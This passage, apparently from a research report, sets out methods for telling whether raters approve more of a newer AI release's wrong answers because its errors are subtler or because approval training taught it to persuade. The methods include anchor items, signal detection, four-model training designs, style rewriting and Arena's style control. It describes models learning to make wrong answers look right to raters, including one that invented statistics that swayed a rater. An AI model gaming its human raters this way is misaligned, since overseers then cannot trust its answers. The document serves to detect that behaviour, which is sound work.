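The usual version treats item effects as random draws unrelated to which release erred. The 100 items in the table violate this assumption, because the newer release's errors are mostly on items that are hard to check. β would therefore include some of the effect of that difficulty, which could be mistaken for an effect of the release. Giving every item its own fixed coefficient avoids this, but then only items that both releases got wrong contribute to β, and there are again too few of them. A reasonable compromise is to keep the random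 effects and add a separate measure of how hard each item is to check.

The equation also assumes that the release has the same effect on every item. If the newer release is more convincing only on hard questions, β will average the effect across easy and hard questions, and the developer should let it vary with difficulty. Some raters must also judge both releases. If one group judged the older release and another group the newer one, no regression can separate differences between the raters from differences between the models.

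### When the old items become too easy

After a few releases, models stop making errors on a fixed set of items, so raters have no wrong answers to judge. Items that every model gets right also no longer distinguish between models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which analysed the responses of up to 192 models to eight safety tests, dropped every item on which all the models scored the same. A developer therefore has to add harder items while keeping the new results comparable with earlier ones.

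Educational testers do this by keeping some old items, called anchors, in each new test and using item response theory to put both tests on one scale. The two-parameter version gives the probability that a model of ability θ solves an item as

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, as in the Rasch model described earlier, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty solves it 88% of the time if a is 2 and 62% if a is 0.5.

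The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities the same, so two tests analysed separately will give numbers that can't be compared. The anchors make it possible to put both tests on one scale. Suppose the anchors' difficulties average 0.5 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one, with the same spread. Adding 0.8 to every number on the new scale lines up the anchors and puts the new items and models on the old scale. Each link adds some error. If the errors are independent and equally large, a chain of four links has twice the standard error of a single link.

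*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied nearly the same formula to AI, treating each benchmark as one large item. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one served as the anchors connecting the two. The researchers dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks and set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark, to zero. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 was at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

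*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) linked 40 tests from 2024 to 2026 in a similar way. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was evaluated on 17 of them, so its scores connected tests from across the period. As a test became too easy, it separated the top models less well, and the method automatically gave it less weight in comparing them.

Difficulty is hardest to estimate for new questions. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them. A developer that introduces harder questions with a new release has the same problem, and should run several older models on those questions too.

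The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) stresses that researchers need to verify this, which requires the result for each item. Ho and colleagues found exceptions in their own data, where Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) adds that the items should be independent once ability is taken into account, which can be doubtful for AI benchmarks. For example, several questions about the same passage are not independent evidence of a model's ability.

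A scale built from models' scores measures how hard items are to solve, so it can't correct for how hard they are to check. To track raters over time, θ would have to represent a rater's skill and b the difficulty of spotting a particular error. The anchors would be old questions paired with their original wrong answers, word for word. If the developer kept only the questions and had the new release answer them, a more convincing answer would look like a harder item.

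### What went wrong in the 1986 reading test

Anchors work only if people respond to them the same way each time. Small changes can spoil them, as happened in 1986 with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American schoolchildren. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes how the reading scores, compared with earlier results, suggested a substantial drop for 9- and 17-year-olds and a slight improvement for 13-year-olds.

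*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Education Week, 1988) reports that an expert panel attributed the apparent collapse in reading scores between 1984 and 1986 to changes in the test's design and administration. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, dissented, arguing that the declines were real. A longer analysis, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), found that average reading proficiency fell slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and recovered by 1988, according to Education Week (1990). Much of the apparent collapse probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick (1992) also attributes the drop partly to changes in the order and context of the questions.

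The questions were the same, so checking their wording would have found nothing wrong. The 1990 report concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It recommended using new items for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

A developer can make the same mistake by moving its anchor answers from a session of 10 ratings to one of 40, placing them after a run of much harder items, or adding a search button to the rating page. If it has to change the procedure, it should rate the same answers under both the old and new procedures for one round and measure the difference.

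NAEP has kept a long-term trend test, with results comparable back to the early 1970s, alongside a main test that could change with the curriculum. According to the National Assessment Governing Board, the two tests' trend lines do not quite match in the years they both cover. An AI developer could also keep a frozen set of items for measuring change and a current set that reflects what people now ask. The two sets may show different trends because they measure different things.

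### Measuring difficulty without the compared models

Several of these designs need a measure of difficulty, and it should not come from the releases under comparison. If a developer calls an item hard because the older release failed it, some of those failures will have been bad luck, so any new release will seem to have improved on hard items. Measuring difficulty by the raters' verdicts on the compared answers is worse. If the newer release writes more convincing wrong answers, its items will look harder to check, and correcting for difficulty will remove the persuasion effect that the developer is trying to detect.

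The most direct solution is to have a separate group of raters judge an unrelated model's wrong answers to the same items. The share they approve measures how hard it is to catch errors on each item. This method requires extra ratings, and its results depend somewhat on which model supplied the errors, so two or three unrelated models would be better than one.

A measure that takes less work is the average success rate of a panel of other models, like the 15 in *Variation in Verification*. The panel should leave out close relatives of the compared releases, because related models tend to fail on the same items. Human solving time is another option. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) examines a measure by the evaluator METR that rates models by how long the tasks they can complete take people. An hour of human work is easier to interpret than a point on a statistical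 scale. But neither success rates nor solving times measure how hard an item is to check.

What is hard for a model also differs from what is hard for a person because models can draw on a huge store of memorised text. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 of the 50 physics problems. Chandra and colleagues describe one problem that a person could not attempt without the paper that explains its notation, and infer that the models have memorised much of the literature. Memory is less help in avoiding some mistakes that a person would notice. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem on which GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts. The question asked for their sum, but the model added their reciprocals each time. A rater can catch this error by rereading the question, without redoing any physics.

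### Changes in the raters

Even when the items stay the same, the people who judge them can change. A developer may hire different raters or pay them differently, and the same raters may come to trust AI more. Having today's raters re-rate old answers corrects for all of these changes.

Suppose raters approved 42% of the older release's wrong answers in January and 52% of the newer release's in December. In December the developer mixes the stored January answers with the new ones, hides which release wrote them, and assigns them to raters at random. If these raters approve 48% of the old wrong answers, 6 of the 10 points come from the change in raters and 4 from the change in release. Confirming the smaller effect takes much more data, because distinguishing 48% from 52% with 80% power requires about 2,450 wrong answers per release.

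Re-rating also removes the effect of a changed time limit, provided raters get the same limit for old and new answers. But if the newer release writes longer answers, the same three minutes allow less checking per line. To test for this, the developer can give a random subset of the ratings a generous limit. If the difference between the releases disappears in those ratings, raters can find the errors but don't have enough time under the usual limit.

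Raters may also check less because they expect fewer errors, which can be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that looked for errors in companies' financial statements. Each lookup took the reviewer 3 minutes, and each missed error lost it 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of the statements contained an error (27 minutes divided by 600). When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose. People may not behave the same way, but a rater who believes the newest model is nearly always right has the same reason to save effort. Hiding the release's name and telling raters the same thing about the expected error rate in every round each remove part of that reason.

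### When errors become rare

Even with the name hidden, raters can notice that most answers are now right. Psychologists have studied how rarity affects searches for targets in images, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. When targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of them, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

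Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people demand more evidence before reporting a target, but it did not reliably reduce their ability to tell targets from other things. The shift in required evidence was large, although smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias.

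Such a shift could produce a large rise in false approval without any change in the answers. Suppose a rater's d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, is 2. With the threshold for calling something an error set midway, the rater approves 16% of wrong answers and rejects 16% of right ones. If that threshold rises by 0.7 units on the same scale, the rater approves 38% of wrong answers and rejects only about 4% of right ones. A developer should therefore always report false rejection next to false approval. If false approval rises while false rejection falls, the raters may just have become more lenient.

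It's uncertain how far the finding applies to AI answers, because reading an argument is quite different from searching an image. Raters of AI answers also often don't learn whether they were right, and the shift was larger when people were told this after each trial. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and people start to count more borderline cases as targets. Raters could likewise reject more answers as errors became rarer.

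The simplest precaution is to show raters the same proportion of wrong answers from each release, for example half. This makes the comparison fair, but the false approval rate may be lower than in real use, where errors are rarer. To estimate the real rate, the developer can run some sessions with the natural proportion of wrong answers.

Planting known errors can also keep raters alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in only 10% of the ordinary trials. The students found more of the rare targets when 50 extra trials with a T, followed by feedback, were scattered among 250 ordinary ones. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. A developer that plants obvious arithmetic slips may therefore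 make raters better at catching arithmetic slips and little else. Real mistakes from recent models are likely to work better, but the developer has to plant them at the same rate in every round, or the measure itself will change between rounds.

### Answer keys that are wrong

Sometimes the rater is right and the answer key is wrong. This matters more with each release because better models make fewer real errors, while the number of faulty keys stays the same.

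Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had made mistakes on several physics problems besides the one it failed. Consultation with the experts who had contributed those problems revealed subtle errors in the original solutions. Once the experts corrected the solutions, Astra's answers to those problems were all found to be correct. Before the corrections, a rater who approved those answers would have seemed to be fooled.

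Ansari and colleagues worked with experts to check six physics benchmarks. Of 308 apparent errors, they attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference solutions, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference solution gave √6P/18, which is equal. For four of the benchmarks, the experts audited only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. Faulty reference solutions are more common among such questions, so these proportions don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole.

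The Dutch puzzles in *The Shared Word* show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Of the 28 answers by GPT-5.6 Sol that did not match the key, 3 were valid alternatives. A much weaker model had 188 such answers, and none was valid.

Even a few wrong answer keys can make a newer release look more persuasive than an older one when it isn't. Suppose 1% of keys are wrong, and raters approve 40% of truly wrong answers and 90% of right ones from either release. The measured false approval rate is then 41% for an older release that gets 30% of items wrong and 48% for a newer one that gets 5% wrong. Key errors cause the entire 7-point rise, because about a sixth of the newer release's answers that are marked wrong are actually right.

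Restricting the comparison to items scored wrong for both releases makes faulty answer keys a bigger problem in one respect, because two good models will both disagree with a faulty key. If each release truly errs on 10% of items and 1% of keys are wrong, both releases were actually right on about 14% of these items, assuming an error correlation of 0.46, or 45% if their errors are independent. Such items raise the false approval rate of both releases and make any real difference between them look smaller. When strong models agree on the same "wrong" answer, the developer should suspect the key first.

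An AI judge is a poor substitute for an answer key when comparing releases. Kim and colleagues used models' own answers to grade other models and found that each judge overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones. A developer that grades every release with the same judge will eventually mark more and more correct answers wrong as its newer models surpass the judge.

The remedy is to have experts work out the answers again without knowing which model or rater disagreed with the key. The 390 or so both-wrong items are few enough to check this way, and the experts should do so before the raters see them. Checking only one model's rejected answers would favour that model, so *The Shared Word* also reviewed 532 answers marked wrong that had come up at least six times across all its experiments, accepted three of them, and rescored every model with the corrected key.

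## Telling subtler errors from learned persuasion

Suppose an older and a newer release answer the same questions, the same raters judge both without knowing which is which, and experts have checked the answer key. On questions that both releases got wrong, the raters approve 42% of the older release's answers and 52% of the newer one's. A harder mix of questions can't explain this increase, but either subtler errors or learned persuasion could account for all 10 points.

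A developer can try to separate subtler errors from learned persuasion by training extra models, following one model through its training, rewriting the answers in a common style, or analysing the pattern of the raters' mistakes, though each method can give misleading results.

### Comparing four models instead of two

Two releases usually differ in both ability and training. To vary these separately, the developer takes the base model behind each release, meaning the model before any training on preferences, and trains two copies of it. One copy earns its reward from raters' approval, or from a reward model that predicts approval. The other earns it from an answer key. All four models then answer the same questions, and raters judge the wrong answers to questions that all four got wrong. With invented false approval rates:

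| | Trained for correctness | Trained for approval | Effect of approval training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older base model | 30% | 36% | 6 points |
| Newer base model | 42% | 58% | 16 points |
| Rise | 12 points | 22 points | 10 points |

False approval rises by 22 points between the two approval-trained models. It also rises by 12 points between the two correctness-trained models, which no one rewarded for convincing raters, so greater capability accounts for 12 of the 22. The other 10 arise because approval training has a larger effect on the newer model:

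(58 − 36) = (42 − 30) + [(58 − 42) − (36 − 30)]

The 10 points depend on both the approval reward and the newer model's greater capability, perhaps because a more capable model is better at learning what raters like. They count as learned persuasion because they would disappear without the approval reward. They are the difference between the 16 points that approval training added to the newer model's false approval and the 6 it added to the older model's. If it had added 6 points to both, false approval would have risen by only 12 points from the older model to the newer one, all from capability, even though both models had learned to persuade.

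The result can depend on the scale, because a rise from 30% to 36% is not obviously the same size as one from 42% to 48%. On the log-odds scale of the regression described earlier, approval training adds 0.27 for the older model and 0.65 for the newer one, so the effect grows in both log-odds and percentage points. The developer should not rely on an increase that appears on only one scale.

This design also needs a lot of data. Detecting the 10-point difference between the two training effects with 80% power takes about 730 questions that all four models get wrong, or about 510 if raters' verdicts on answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3. Detecting a simple 10-point rise between two models takes roughly half as many. The developer must pay for the extra training runs too. Smaller models would be cheaper to train, but they may not learn the same ways of persuading raters.

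The biggest risk is a correctness-trained baseline that explains its answers poorly, as Wen and colleagues' correctness-trained reading model did. If clearer explanations would have raised the newer correctness-trained model's false approval rate in the example from 42% to 50%, then 20 of the 22 points come from capability and only 2 from the larger effect of approval training. One solution is to reward the correctness-trained copies for clear explanations too, but only when the answer is right, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their helpful prover.

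The baseline can also include some persuasion. A newer base model was probably trained on more web text written by earlier, approval-trained chatbots, and it may have picked up their style. In that case, some of the 12 points would come from other models' approval training. The developer should also use the same reward model for both generations, since a change in the reward would otherwise look like a change in how the models respond to it.

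A real case comes close to providing half of this design. In April 2025 Willison (2025) reproduced a statement from Arena about Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model. The version Meta had entered on the site was customised for human preference, and Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then published more than 2,000 of that version's battles and added the public version to the site. Comparing two versions of one model, only one of them tuned to please voters, is a natural test of learned persuasion. But Arena's votes don't show which answers were wrong, and there is no matching pair from an older generation.

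### Following false approval through training

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The checkpoints all have the same size and initial training. If approval training teaches persuasion, false approval should rise from one checkpoint to the next, even when accuracy stays flat.

The earlier example, in which a model can't solve a problem and the reward model scores a well-argued wrong answer one point above a bare one, gives an idea of the curve to expect. Suppose raters approve 60% of the well-argued answers and 30% of the bare ones. As the training pushes harder (a higher β), false approval rises:

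| β | Share of well-argued answers | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 49% |
| 1 | 73% | 52% |
| 2 | 88% | 56% |

If learned persuasion is the cause, the rise in false approval should slow as bare answers become scarce. If subtler errors are the cause, false approval should rise mainly when the model is also becoming more capable. Wen and colleagues compared only the start and end of training, so their study can't show how false approval changed in between.

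Errors can become subtler even when accuracy stays flat. A program that used to fail most of its tests may now fail only one, but it still counts as wrong. In one example that Wen and colleagues published, the share of tests passed rose from 0% before RLHF to 26.8% after it. In another, it fell from 58.1% to 32.6%. Raters accepted the post-RLHF program in both cases. The first program may have become more convincing partly because it was closer to being right, but that can't explain the second. A developer should therefore track the share of tests passed, or an expert's rating of how serious each error is, as well as accuracy.

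If accuracy rises during training, the developer should track only the questions that the model gets wrong at every checkpoint. The developer can also train a second branch from the same starting point, with a reward for correctness instead of approval. If false approval rises just as much on that branch, something other than the approval reward is responsible.

Rising false approval during the newer release's training shows that the training taught persuasion, but the older release's training may have taught just as much. To explain a difference between the releases, the developer has to track false approval during the training of both.

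### Rewriting wrong answers in a common style

If raters approve more of the newer release's wrong answers because of how they are written, the gap between the releases should shrink when another writer presents the same content. The developer can have an unrelated model rewrite both releases' wrong answers in one plain style, with similar length and layout, and ask new raters to judge them. Suppose raters approved 42% of the older release's wrong answers and 52% of the newer release's, but approve 45% and 48% of the rewritten versions. The gap has fallen from 10 points to 3, so about 7 points came from presentation.

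*Beyond the Surface* (2025) applied a similar method to AI judges to study self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own answers when judging. Rewriting the answers in a humorous style lowered the self-preference score from 2.0% to 1.2% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers checked that the rewriting had barely changed the meaning. Some self-preference remained, which suggests that the content mattered too.

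The rewriting model might correct the error or make it more obvious, so a developer needs a stricter check. This is fairly easy for programs, since the rewritten version should pass and fail exactly the same tests as the original. For arguments, an expert has to confirm that the error remains. The developer should also check that the rewriting has removed the differences in style. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) trained simple classifiers to see whether style alone revealed the preferred answers. A developer could train one to guess which release an answer came from. If the classifier still succeeds after rewriting, raters may be noticing the same differences.

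A difference that survives rewriting may still come from learned persuasion, because a model can also persuade with content, which a faithful rewrite preserves. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the model chose the same wrong answer to a question about funding open-access journals before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, it gave a general argument. Afterwards, it quoted a made-up passage full of statistics, including a $1.7 billion annual benefit to the British economy, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

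Rewriting shows which features of an answer convince raters, but not how the model acquired them. Even if the difference disappears, training for approval may not have caused it, since a more capable model may write better without being rewarded for it. Rewriting is most useful when those features suggest a remedy. Wen and colleagues found that wrong programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching than those written before it. If raters catch more errors when code is divided into clear parts, a developer can require that layout whatever the cause.

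### Arena's style control

Arena corrects for presentation statistically, without rewriting anything. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley–Terry model behind the rankings: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. With length alone, the probability that model A beats model B becomes

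1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γz)))

where β_A and β_B are the models' strengths and γ is the effect of length. The length difference z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. It is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. If γ were 1.2, an answer of 600 tokens would beat an equally strong model's answer of 300 tokens 60% of the time. Style control attributes that advantage to length and leaves it out of the model's score.

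Length was by far the most important of the four. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

The method can correct only for features that someone has thought to measure. When Arena later added emoji and emotional tone, the customised Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 3 dropped in rank, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. No one has yet added a feature for invented statistics. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* noted that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat, so Arena stopped applying the correction to search by default.

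Style control can also remove real quality. Li and colleagues give the example of a worked explanation, which may make an answer both longer and better. They call their analysis observational and say that randomised trials would be needed to isolate the effects. If a developer compares two releases and the newer one nearly always writes longer answers, the regression also can't easily separate the effect of length from the effect of the release.

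More fundamentally, the regression uses votes but no data on which answers are right, so it can estimate how much voters like long answers but not whether length makes them miss errors. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* describes a more direct approach, available since July 2026. AI search agents check individual claims in the answers, and a model's score then combines votes with accuracy, which has a weight of 25%.

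Arena has checked over 2 million claims for this ranking. About 87% of those in ordinary chat were true, and voters' preferences were only weakly related to factual accuracy. Preference scores have climbed over time for nearly all developers, but only OpenAI's models have also steadily become more accurate. The accuracy of Google's and Anthropic's models has stayed about the same over the past year. Grok 4.1, which had nearly tied with Claude Opus 4.5 on general prompts in late 2025, was much less accurate than Grok 4.

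This is the best public sign so far that approval and correctness can diverge between releases. But voters may have preferred the newer answers because they were more useful, and a true claim can appear in an answer that is wrong overall. The figures also can't show why approval and correctness diverge, since either subtler errors or learned persuasion could produce the pattern.

### Do raters discriminate less, or approve more readily?

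Signal detection theory separates two reasons for a rise in false approval. Raters may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or more willing to approve answers in general. The theory assumes that a rater forms an impression of how likely each answer is to be right and approves the answer if that impression exceeds some threshold. Right answers make a better impression on average, but some wrong answers make a better impression than some right ones.

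Let H be the share of right answers that raters approve, and F the share of wrong ones. Sensitivity, the d′ used earlier, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.3) is −0.52. A negative c means that raters lean towards approval. Two invented outcomes for a newer release show the difference:

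| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older release | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Newer release, raters less sensitive | 80% | 45% | 0.97 | −0.36 |
| Newer release, raters more lenient | 96% | 50% | 1.75 | −0.88 |

False approval rises more in the lenient case, although those raters can tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before. The gap between approval and correctness can be even more misleading. If 80% of the answers are right in every case, the gap is −2 points for the older release, −7 when raters become less sensitive and +7 when they become more lenient. A developer who tracked only the gap would miss the case in which raters had become much less sensitive.

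Subtler errors and learned persuasion can each lower both d′ and c, so a fall in d′ is not proof of subtler errors, nor is a fall in c proof of persuasion. Suppose training makes only the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 45% of them and still approve 90% of the right ones. Then d′ falls to 1.41 and c to −0.58. Subtler errors that raised false approval by the same amount would give the same values, because both measures depend only on how the answers look to raters.

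The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues is a real example. With the task-specific reward, d′ fell even though the model had not become more capable, so its training was the likely cause.

A fall in c is ambiguous too. It might come from persuasive writing that makes all answers look better, from raters' growing trust in AI, or from a session in which errors are rare. If raters judge both releases' answers in the same session without knowing which release wrote each one, trust should affect both equally. Any remaining difference in c then comes from the answers, but better writing alone could still produce it. In *Variation in Verification*, the same AI checkers approved slightly more right answers and many more wrong ones when stronger models had written them, which is a shift in c towards approval.

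The formulas also assume that raters' impressions of right answers vary as much as their impressions of wrong ones. Confidence ratings can help test this. With the five-point scale used by Wen and colleagues, for example, a researcher can recalculate H and F with the threshold for approval set at 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% confidence. If d′ stays about the same, the assumption is reasonable. But with only 100 right and 100 wrong answers per release, a d′ of 1.81 has a margin of error of about 0.4, so smaller changes would be hard to detect.

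### Why a persuasion test can't settle it

Standard persuasion tests give conflicting results about which models are persuasive, so the simpler approach of comparing both releases' scores on one test may not show whether the newer release has learned to persuade. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published methods on the same 15 models. The tasks included arguing for a political opinion, convincing another model of a false fact, and playing a con artist who asks for money.

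Seven models came first on at least one method. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Across the eight methods that gave reliable scores, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25. Among the five most advanced models it was 0.00, so a developer comparing two recent releases could find that two methods rank them in opposite orders. Random error probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since each of the eight methods ranked the models consistently across two halves of its items.

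This is partly because the scores depend on a model's willingness to do the task as well as its ability. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of a game in which it was told to trick another model into saying a secret word, and each refusal counted as zero. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told to argue for a false fact, it corrected the fact in 64% of its attempts. When it did argue as instructed, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. A newer release's score could therefore change because it refuses more or less often, even if its ordinary mistakes are as convincing as before.

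For five of the eight methods, scores also had a correlation of between 0.58 and 0.90 with general capability, measured as a combination of knowledge and instruction-following. A higher score on one of these tests may therefore mean only that the newer model is more capable, which is the explanation the developer is trying to separate from learned persuasion.

Every method instructs the model to persuade, so even a perfect test of this kind would measure deliberate persuasion rather than whether the model has learned from its reward to make wrong answers look right when someone simply asks a question. A model could learn to do that without being good at deliberate persuasion, and a skilled debater could still explain its mistakes plainly. Most of the methods also measure the effect on another AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, which may not respond as people do.

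### What each test predicts

The table shows how each cause would affect false approval on a fixed set of wrong answers. The prediction for more trusting raters assumes that raters judged the older release months before the newer one and judged all checkpoints of one release together.

| | Subtler errors | Learned persuasion | More trusting raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models | Similar rise under both rewards | Larger rise under the approval reward | Similar rise under both rewards |
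| Checkpoints | Rises as the model becomes more able | Rises with approval training, even if accuracy is flat | No trend |
| Common style | Rise mostly remains | Rise shrinks if the persuasion lies in style | Rise remains |
| Signal detection | d′ falls, and c may fall too | d′ falls, c falls, or both | c falls, d′ stays the same |

Outsiders can rewrite answers and calculate d′ and c for any model they can query. They need an answer key, paid raters, and answers from the older release, saved before the developer withdraws it. These tests can show whether a new release's errors are harder to catch and which features make them so, but they can't establish whether training for approval was the cause.

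The tests that vary the training can establish that, but outsiders can run them only on open models. Someone with enough computing power can train four copies from two published base models, and the makers of Tulu and OLMo publish models from several stages of training. The results show what a training method can do, but they don't show what a company's training did to its latest release.

For closed models, the developer would have to help, but it wouldn't need to hand over the models. It could have each checkpoint, or each of the four models, answer questions chosen by outsiders, and send them only the unlabeled answers. The outsiders could then mark the answers against their own key and have their own raters judge them before learning which model wrote each one.
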